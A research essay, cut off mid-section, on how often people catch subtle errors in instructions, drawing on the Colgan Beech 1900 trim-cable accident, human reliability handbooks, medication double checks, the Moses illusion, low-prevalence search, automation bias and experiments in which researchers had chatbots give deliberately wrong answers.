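The Flight Safety Foundation's *Misrigged Elevator-trim Cable Cited in Raytheon Beech 1900 Loss-of-control Accident* (2005) quotes the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was the improper replacement of the cable, followed by an inadequate functional check. The NTSB listed the wrong drawing only as a factor, along with the pilots' failure to follow their checklists.

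The two technicians told investigators that they had referred to the manual and that the drawing had not confused them. Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, concludes from this that the drawing is irrelevant and blames the skipped steps. But he also quotes an NTSB maintenance report in which the same technicians admit to winding the cable and installing the drum to match the drawing.

These statements are compatible, because a person who believes a wrong drawing has no reason to feel confused by it. The technicians' answer is therefore weak evidence that the drawing had no effect. Asking participants in a trial whether the instructions confused them would have the same problem, since those whom the error fooled completely will answer no.

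Stephen Carbone, who investigated the maintenance for the NTSB, argues in Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned IV* that the true cause was instead poor training, since a properly trained mechanic would not have let the cable come loose. That plausibly explains why the cable needed replacing. But Carbone also writes that the manual showed the drum correctly and that someone installed it backwards, and the NTSB found the opposite on both points.

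#### Nineteen years without a report

According to Aerossurance, the wrong drawing had been in the manual since 1984, and the manufacturer said nobody had ever reported a problem with it. In *When the Maintenance Manual is Wrong* (AviationPros, 2010), John Goglia, who was a member of the NTSB at the time of the investigation, supposed that mechanics had seen the mistake and rigged the cables correctly for years without getting the manual changed.

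This fits the survey, in which half the technicians seldom reported errors. But some mechanics may instead have used the lead wire and never relied on the drawing, and others may have copied the drawing, found the tabs moving the wrong way and quietly redone the job. None of these cases would have produced a change request, so 19 years without a complaint is very weak evidence of how many people the drawing misled.

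Another wrong drawing turned up in the Beech 1900 manuals even after the revisions that followed the crash. An operator installed a new rudder-trim cable and found that the tab moved in the opposite direction to the cockpit control (AIN, 2007). Raytheon traced the problem to an illustration. The error was much like the one in the Colgan case, but this time someone noticed the reversal and reported it.

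### Should people follow the manual to the letter?

Safety researchers disagree about how closely people should follow written procedures. Andrew Hale and David Borys describe two positions in their 2013 review *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* On the first view, experts can work out the safe way to do a job in advance, so departures are violations that managers should prevent. On the second, no set of rules covers every situation, and skilled workers keep things safe by adapting the rules to the job. Sidney Dekker, in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003), is closer to the second position, but he argues that people can fail either by sticking to a procedure that doesn't fit or by changing it without knowing enough about the consequences.

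The NTSB took the strict side after the Colgan crash and an earlier one. In January 2003 an Air Midwest Beech 1900D crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. A mechanic had skipped nine steps of the rigging procedure while adjusting the tension of the elevator cables. The work left the elevator with only about half its normal downward travel, and the aircraft, which was also loaded too heavily towards the tail, became uncontrollable.

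One of the skipped steps was calibrating the flight recorder, which required moving the elevator to 14 degrees nose-down. The elevator would move only to about 7 degrees. The NTSB concluded that the step would probably have exposed the fault and prevented the accident. It recommended closer FAA supervision to make sure that maintenance staff follow every step unless authorized to skip one.

This is strong evidence for compliance, but it also shows why sensible people skip steps. The manual had no separate procedure for adjusting cable tension, so the mechanic picked out the steps that seemed relevant. The mechanic thought calibrating a recorder was unnecessary. That step doesn't look like a test of the elevator, and people who shorten a procedure can't always tell which steps also serve as checks. The inspector knew about the omissions and believed the manufacturer didn't intend the whole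 procedure to be done for this job.

The best evidence for adaptation is the change requests, which record hundreds of occasions when someone recognised that a manual was wrong, incomplete or unclear. If all those technicians had followed the text anyway, some would have damaged aircraft, and others couldn't have finished the job. If the mechanics Goglia described existed, they prevented accidents by not following the drawing.

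The Colgan case doesn't fit either position neatly. The technicians departed from the correct instruction to use a lead wire but followed the incorrect drawing. They couldn't have followed the manual completely anyway, because its text and drawing disagreed, and someone would have had to notice this and decide which to believe. Their substitute for the lead wire was a reasonable way to keep track of which pulley each end of the cable went through, which was the problem they had in mind. It didn't protect against a mistake at the drum, which they had no reason to expect.

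Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the worker has noticed the error. If they have, they can work around it, and following the text would be more dangerous. But workers usually miss subtle errors, almost by definition, so they can't adapt to them, and any shortcut they take for other reasons may skip the step that would have revealed the error. This favours strict compliance as long as the procedure has some redundancy. We can't tell from the surveys how large the advantage is, because nobody compared the outcomes of jobs that followed the manual with those of jobs that didn't.

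It is also hard to get people to do required checks. After the Colgan crash, the FAA ordered a functional check following any work on the elevator trim of these aircraft. The order took effect on 15 October 2003. The next day another airline, CommutAir, had an incident with a trim wheel that someone had reinstalled incorrectly, and the NTSB found that the mechanic had not done the check.

### What a person at home lacks

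Strict compliance makes sense if competent people have prepared the procedure and corrected it over the years, but a chatbot may have composed its steps a moment ago. Workers who adapt a procedure need to know what each part is for, and a beginner following a chatbot's instructions usually doesn't.

The most obvious safeguard missing at home is other people. A puzzled technician can ask a colleague, and after work on critical systems such as flight controls, a different person must inspect the result. Checkers in general miss a good many errors, and an inspector who shares the mechanic's misunderstanding adds little, as the Colgan case shows. But someone fitting a brake pad alone in a garage will usually have to inspect and test-drive their own work, and there may be no one else to catch a mistake.

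Technicians also have more to check instructions against than people using a chatbot do. An aircraft manual gives text, drawings and a parts catalogue, and it specifies which individual aircraft each procedure applies to. Checking whether a procedure applies is slow, and some technicians told Chaparro and colleagues that searching for information could take half the time on a job. A chatbot answers in seconds, but it may not have asked which version of the product the person owns. Its instructions and any summary it adds come from the same model, so agreement between them is poor evidence that either is right. People at home can photograph the parts before taking anything apart, which is similar to using a lead wire, if they think of it or the instructions include it.

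Corrections to a chatbot's instructions are also harder to deliver. Once the FAA knew about the trim drawing, it ordered every operator to mark the error in the manual in pen and insert a corrected figure before the next work on the trim. It could do this because everyone used the same manual and it knew which aircraft the manual covered. A chatbot can write different steps for each person who asks. Even if its developer fixes the fault, people who have already saved or followed the old answer are unlikely to hear about it, whereas the manufacturer of the Ram trucks could send their owners a recall.

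A confused reader can ask a chatbot what a step means, which is an advantage over a manual. On average, 22% of the change requests concerned unclear wording, and some of the damage technicians reported might not have happened if they could have asked what the manual meant. But unclear wording also often leads technicians to ask a colleague, which is useful. If a reader instead asks the chatbot that made the error, its fluent explanation may settle their doubt without correcting the error.

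These differences make it unsafe to apply the technicians' percentages to people at home. Technicians probably notice more errors and have more ways to recover from them, but they also work on far more complicated machines and may take shortcuts out of confidence. A beginner may follow the steps more faithfully than a professional, which makes skipping a check less likely but doesn't help when the instructions give a wrong value.

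## How often people catch errors, and why they miss them

Published figures for how often people miss an error range from well under 1% to more than 90%. The lowest are estimates for trained staff making a required check, and the highest come from people who are busy with the task itself. An evaluator can use a figure to judge what a trial is likely to find if the trial's readers resemble the people the figure describes.

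### The nuclear industry's estimates

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power stations need a probability for each human mistake that could matter. Many of them start from Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1983. It includes these estimates for someone checking another person's work:

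| Kind of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Routine check with written materials | 10% |
| One-off check, when something has alerted the checker | 5% |
| Check that requires active work, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Routine check by a second checker, or by the other member of a two-person team | 50% |
| Check of equipment whose state affects the checker's own safety | 0.1% |

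Each estimate has an error factor of 5, so the right value for a particular job could plausibly be from a fifth of the estimate to five times it. For a routine check with written materials, the range is 2% to 50%.

Most of the handbook's estimates are extrapolations from similar tasks in other fields, according to Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983). The ranges are judgements, not statistical confidence limits. The estimates assume qualified staff with at least six months in the job, working in normal conditions without unusual stress. Bell and Swain advise analysts to use better data wherever they can find it.

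At least one independent study has tested the handbook's method. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) cites a 1997 study by Barry Kirwan and colleagues that compared it with two other methods and found reasonable accuracy for all three. That description is generous by most standards, since only 38% of the assessors' estimates across the three methods were within a factor of three of the true value, and 72% were within a factor of ten. The study tested the method as a whole, not the checking figures in particular. Those figures are good enough to tell an evaluator that people catch more errors by measuring than by looking, but not to predict the result of a trial.

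### What operators correct in simulators

The NRC collects newer evidence in its IDHEAS-DATA report, which combines simulator records, plant records, published experiments and expert judgement. It commissioned *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) to add to its data on digital control rooms. The researchers reviewed records of licensed South Korean crews training in full-scale simulators and counted how many errors the crews corrected, regardless of whether the person who made the error or a colleague noticed it.

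The crews left 88 of 128 errors (69%) uncorrected in simulators of older control rooms with analogue instruments, and 186 of 251 (74%) in simulators of digital ones. The digital control rooms seemed to help with only some kinds of error. Crews failed to correct 44% of their errors in gathering and reporting information, but 87% of their errors in operating the controls. Park and colleagues suggest that large shared displays make information easier to check, while finding the right screen for a control adds work and new chances for mistakes.

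The same report covers experiments in which people worked alone on simplified simulators. Licensed operators failed to correct 64 of their 79 errors (81%), and students with brief training failed to correct 144 of 150 (96%). On the more complex of the two simulators, the students corrected none of their 82 errors.

These percentages are much higher than the handbook's 10%, but they measure something different. The handbook's figure is for a person whose job at that moment is to check a particular piece of work. The simulator studies measured how often people corrected errors while running the plant, and counted every uncorrected error as a failure, even if an operator noticed it and left it alone because it was harmless. Still, the simulator studies are closer to what happens in a home garage, where nobody has the job of checking.

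Some people noticed their error almost at once and started to correct it within seconds. Others found it only when a later step repeated the task or involved the same equipment. Park and colleagues infer that for experts, correction may depend more on how much the procedure repeats itself than on expertise. The inference rests on few cases, but it implies that a short chatbot procedure that never returns to an earlier step would give its reader little chance to catch a mistake.

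### Double checks of medicines and spreadsheets

Hospitals provide more direct evidence about checking, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, reports that over 90% of the required double checks took place, but only about 1% were independent. Usually one nurse told the other what to expect. When double checking was mandatory, the researchers found no significant association between it and errors.

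Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it. Checks may work better when someone has a reason for them, or careful nurses may both check more and make fewer mistakes. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

A randomised trial got a more encouraging result for double checks. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that didn't match the patient's weight. With a single check, 54% caught the wrong vial, compared with 100% with a double check. For the wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%.

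The difference between the two errors matters more here than the difference between the two groups. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to do a calculation to find a wrong dose. Even when nurses checked in pairs, two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose. A wrong torque value in AI instructions is more like the wrong dose, because the reader has to compare it with another source to notice the error.

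People miss errors even when finding them is their only task. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They found 63% of the errors working alone and 83% in groups of three.

### Why two checks are not independent

If one student misses 37% of the errors, three students working independently should all miss the same error only 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), but Panko's groups missed 17%. This calculation assumes every error is equally hard to find. If some are much harder than others, all three students will tend to miss the same ones. For the same reason, comparing two reviewers' lists underestimates the number of errors neither found.

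Checkers also influence each other. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed the use of human checks in hazardous industries and examined them at a British nuclear operator. They describe several ways in which a second check can fail along with the first:

- The first person passes on information that leads the second to expect a particular answer, as in most of the nurses' checks.
- The second person doesn't like to question someone more senior.
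- Each person relies on the other to catch any mistake.
- The check becomes a habit, and people sign for it without really looking.

Watson and Sides found little evidence on how well two-person checks work in practice, and note that one person working alone sometimes does better than two. When a check needs to be independent, they recommend that the checker work at a different time and place and use a different source of information. The inspector in the Colgan case did none of these things.

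Analysts allow for this by raising the second checker's chance of missing an error that the first one missed. If *p* is the second checker's chance of missing an error when working independently, the handbook's formula for moderate dependence is:

chance of missing what the first checker missed = (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7

Suppose each of two checkers would miss 10% of errors alone. The second then misses (1 + 0.6) ÷ 7, or about 23%, of what the first one missed. Both miss 10% × 23%, or 2.3%, of all the errors, instead of the 1% that simple multiplication would give. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, also give formulas for low and high dependence:

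| Dependence | Formula | Second checker misses, of what the first missed | Both miss, of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *p* | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under moderate dependence, a better second checker helps surprisingly little. If the original second checker misses 23% of the errors the first one missed, a replacement who would miss only 1% alone lowers that to about 15%, because the formula never gives less than one in seven. Keeping the original second checker but making the check independent would lower it to 10%. The fractions in these formulas are conventions based on judgement, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the advice to spend effort on independence is probably sound.

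An analyst using Boring and Gertman's worksheets chooses the level of dependence by checking whether the same people are involved, whether the two actions are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place and whether there are new cues. When the same people repeat an action soon afterwards in the same place, the analyst treats the dependence as complete, so the second attempt gets no credit.

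Rereading a chatbot's instructions a minute later, in the same garage, gives a person little independent check on them. Looking up the torque in the owner's manual is a much more independent check, even though the same person does it, because the number comes from a different source. The manual can also be wrong, as it was for the 2016 Honda Pilot.

### The Moses illusion

People often miss a false statement even when they know the truth. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" The researchers had warned them that some questions might have something wrong with them, and had them read each question aloud so they couldn't skip a word. About 80% answered "two", although they knew that Noah, not Moses, took the animals onto the ark.

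People miss the wrong name only if it resembles the right one. Moses and Noah are both old men from the Bible with a story about water, but hardly anyone answers the question if it names Nixon. The usual explanation is that readers accept a word when it fits the general meaning of the sentence, without checking it closely against what they remember. This normally works well because most sentences are true or nearly so. Checking every word that closely would also make reading very slow.

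Other researchers have repeated the result many times with other questions. In *Moses, Money, and Multiple-Choice* (2021), Felix Speckmann and Christian Unkelbach used a television quiz format and found that the effect persisted when money was at stake.

Expertise helps people catch errors, but not all of them. In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion* (2017), Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh asked history and biology graduate students questions about both subjects that contained false details. They asked, for example, in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold). The students caught more errors in their own subject but still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that highlighting a critical number will make people check it.

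The effect of the text's appearance is less certain. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) reported that fewer people fell for the Moses question when it was in a hard-to-read font, and argued that easy reading makes people less critical. If so, people may be less critical of chatbots' answers because they are so easy to read. But the experiment had only 32 participants. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) tested a related idea by pooling 17 studies, and found that hard-to-read fonts didn't help people avoid tempting wrong answers in a reasoning test. It didn't directly test the Moses illusion, but the evidence that fluent text alone makes people miss errors is weak.

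People following instructions also have more at stake than participants in the standard experiment, and more time to think. Answering "two" has no consequences, whereas a mistake in a repair could ruin a car. On the other hand, the participants knew that there might be errors, and most people following a recipe or a repair guide haven't been warned.

### The low-prevalence effect

Airport security staff and radiologists spend most of their time looking at images with nothing wrong in them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether this affects how well people search. They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The tools were just as easy to see when they were rare, but volunteers missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did,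 and 30% when one in a hundred did.

This seems to happen mostly because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. Both changes are sensible ways to save effort and avoid false alarms, but they cause more misses.

Researchers disagreed early on about whether the method was partly responsible for the result. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing the "nothing there" key and often realised their mistake a moment too late. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect of rarity largely went away. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder searches in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* and found that the effect remained even though people could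 correct themselves. Hasty key presses therefore probably explain some of the misses in easy searches, but not the whole effect.

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence outside the laboratory that people miss more problems when problems are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

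An earlier study of radiologists, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (David Gur and colleagues, 2003), found no significant effect when the share of abnormal images varied from 2% to 28%. But it measured how well the radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones overall, and that ability can stay the same while they become less willing to call anything abnormal. The two findings therefore don't necessarily conflict, although the size of the effect in practice is debatable.

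Nearly all of this research uses images. *Hacking the Human* (Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, 2018) provides the closest evidence for text. People worked through simulated email, and the rarer the malicious messages were, the less accurately people dealt with them. The same effect is plausible for repair or cooking instructions, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### Automation bias in the cockpit and the clinic

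People in the Moses and luggage experiments had no particular reason to trust the source. Research on automation studies people using a machine that is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether such a machine could make people perform worse than they would without it.

In one study, 80 students did several tasks at once in a simple flight simulation, including watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers said that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

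When the aid did not report a problem, students using the aid responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. The students with the aid could see the same gauges but had largely stopped looking at them. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed the instruction 65% of the time.

Professional pilots did much the same as the students in the simulation, who might simply have been careless. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a more realistic simulator. When the system displayed a false engine-fire warning, with no other sign of fire, the pilots shut down the engine. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. Like the Colgan technicians' statements, these memories are a poor guide to why people accepted bad advice.

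In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members relied on the same aid, so their checks weren't independent. Training people specifically about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported problems.

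A more recent example comes from electronic prescribing, where the software's advice resembles a written instruction. For *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. The software sometimes gave correct alerts about dangerous prescriptions, sometimes gave false alerts or missed needed ones, and sometimes had no alerts at all. The students could also check a drug reference that would have shown whether a prescription was safe.

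Correct alerts reduced errors considerably. But when the software failed to warn about a dangerous prescription, students' error rate was 25 to 33 percentage points higher than when they had no alerts. When the software gave a false alert, 52% to 66% of students followed it, across conditions that varied the task's complexity and whether students were interrupted. Neither complexity nor interruption made a clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that people rely too much on automation only when they are overloaded.

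The average effect across studies is smaller. In *Automation Bias*, a review of the medical literature, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt (2012) estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. The effect is smaller partly because some people would have made the wrong decision anyway. Comparing with no advice is often the right way to estimate harm, since a driver without a chatbot might also have guessed the wrong torque.

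It is well established that automated advice can lead people into errors. Researchers disagree more about whether to call this "bias". Following an aid that is right 99% of the time may be sensible overall if it saves a lot of effort, despite the occasional error. This argument is weak for the flight simulation, because the students knew the gauges were accurate and could check them at a glance. It is much stronger for someone using a chatbot with no easy way to check its answer.

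### What to expect for a subtle error in a good procedure

In almost every one of these experiments, the people who missed the error had what they needed to find it. They knew about Noah, could see the gauges or could calculate the dose. A beginner who reads that a wheel needs 100 foot-pounds usually has no idea what the right number is, so paying more attention to the text won't help. It's useful to split the chance of detection into two parts:

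chance of noticing = share of readers who have the information × share of those who use it

Suppose 30% of drivers know the right torque or have the manual with them, and half of those drivers check the chatbot's number against it. Then 15% notice the error and 85% miss it. The 30% and the half are invented, but an evaluator can measure both. They call for different remedies, because a warning to be careful can only raise the share who check among drivers who already have the right torque available.

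The Moses illusion predicts that even some people who know the right value will accept a wrong one if it is similar in kind. Many language model errors are of this sort, such as the right number with the wrong unit, or a weedkiller that is safe for a different crop. A value of an entirely different kind should be much easier to catch.

People are likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If one procedure in twelve contains a single bad step, and each procedure has four steps, only about 2% of the steps are wrong. When tools appeared about that rarely, Wolfe's volunteers missed nearly a third of them, and they at least knew what they were looking for. A trial in which half of the procedures are faulty will therefore probably make readers look more vigilant than they are in real life.

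Multiplying these effects together would be a mistake because they overlap. A person who trusts the source and a person who rarely sees an error may both miss a wrong step because they didn't look closely. No experiment has measured all three effects at once.

A reasonable starting estimate is that ordinary readers will miss a subtle error 70% to 95% of the time, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result. The lower end is close to the share of pairs who missed the wrong dose when double-checking, and the upper end is close to the share of errors that students left uncorrected in the nuclear simulators. For an error that a reader can see without calculating or looking anything up, a better guess is closer to 46%, the share who missed the wrong vial. These ranges are too wide to replace measuring salience, but they make it unwise to plan a trial on the assumption that most people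 will notice the error.

The handbook's 10% figure would be a poor choice for the same purpose. It applies to someone whose job is to check, who knows the equipment and who works from written materials that are presumably right. A person changing a wheel wants to get the wheel on, and may have no written material except the faulty procedure. Even How2Everything's paid annotators, whose job was to check, often missed failures in the pilots.

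The handbook's lowest figure, 0.1%, is for checking equipment that affects the checker's own safety. It may not fit the driver, even though the driver's safety is also at stake. A technician about to open a pipe has a motive to check because they know which valve could kill them if it were left open. A driver may not know that overtightening is dangerous, and so may not see a safety reason to check.

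In some ways, a person at home is better placed to catch errors. Nurses and radiologists do the same check many times a day, and they miss errors partly because it has become routine. Someone changing a wheel for the first time may be nervous, read slowly and look up anything unfamiliar. Distrust of AI could also make some readers more careful than the students were with their flight aid, at least until they have had several good answers in a row.

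The wording of the task can remove most of these differences. If an evaluator tells participants that the instructions may contain mistakes and asks them to report any they find, they will look for mistakes, and we will learn little from their detection rate about people who only want to finish the job.

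## Experiments in which an AI gives people wrong answers

Unlike cockpit alarms and prescription alerts, chatbots give reasons, and people can question them. In most experiments on wrong AI advice, researchers deliberately have the AI give wrong answers and record whether people accept them. Participants usually accept most of the wrong answers they see. But some headline figures leave out everyone who never asked the AI, and some include people who would have made the same mistake without it.

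### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people and registered their predictions beforehand. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

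Participants could choose whether to use a chatbot built on GPT-4o for the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, 238 people had a chatbot and 121 didn't. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, including those where people didn't consult it, they adopted its answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

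The accuracy figures cover everyone, including people who had the chatbot and didn't use it:

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

A wrong chatbot therefore lowered people's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. This is far less than 79.8% because many people would have given the planted answer anyway. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). The second experiment supports this assumption, since participants who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without one.

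The 79.8% and the 27 points are closer than the 14.3 to the case of someone reading a chatbot's repair instructions, because that person has chosen to consult the chatbot. Both figures may still be too high for an average person, because participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy but hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers (72%, compared with 75% without the limit).

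In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they were right. They followed 58% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 80% among the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. We can't tell whether the money or the feedback caused the difference, because the same people got both.

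The rewards and feedback did not reduce the damage from wrong answers, though. People who had them solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was wrong, a loss of about 19 percentage points. For people without them, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a loss of about 12 points. The rewards and feedback improved people's own reasoning more than they protected them from bad answers. An evaluator who recorded only how often people rejected wrong advice would miss this.

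Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people's confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, everyone had to give an answer, but a person with a half-finished repair can stop and find out more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to withhold an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline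 to answer. They chose an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers written in advance. In the second experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Those experiments had no penalty for wrong guesses, so people had little reason to decline to answer. In the next experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In this group, people without AI declined 21% of the questions and people with AI declined 2%. Those with AI were right about half as often (17% compared with 33%) but about twice as confident (74 compared with 38 out of 100).

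Reminding people of the money before every question helped a little. People with AI then declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. The gap was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

In a home repair, declining would mean putting down the wrench and looking for the manual. If a chatbot's answer makes people less likely to do that, it can cause harm even when they didn't already hold a wrong belief. But film trivia is a weak test of this, because people have more reason to care about the answer in a repair. The model was also unusually bad at the task. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest one but often got the others right.

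### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors can miss errors in AI-drafted text, even though they have the knowledge to catch many that would fool a layperson. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained an error or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor addressed all four. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors handled each error inadequately, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

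Some doctors must therefore have edited a faulty draft and left the error in, so an evaluator shouldn't count an edit as a sign that someone noticed the error. The doctors' opinions of the drafts also gave little warning, since 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

The study was small and took place in one hospital system. It shows that doctors let AI errors through, but it had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it doesn't show that patients would have received worse replies than usual.

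*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases, and the other half served as the comparison group.

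Doctors in the group whose AI recommendations included errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Half of the recommendations in the group with errors were sound, and only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

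However, the comparison group had good AI advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Other evidence suggests that at least part of the difference is harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved without AI.

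The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
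|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see each mammogram throughout, much as the students in the flight simulation could see their gauges. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

Doctors did better in a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. Orson Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judge skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, and medical students were more easily misled than experienced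 doctors.

Xu's explanation is that doctors can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, while laypeople treat the reasoning as part of the evidence. The doctors were less resistant when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. People who ask a chatbot for instructions, such as drivers looking up a wheel torque, nearly always see its answer first.

Doctors may also defer to a chatbot less at work than in an experiment. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It's weaker evidence about whether they adopted its errors, since a few wrong assessments could easily go undetected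 among all the notes.

### Doubting the chatbot and following it anyway

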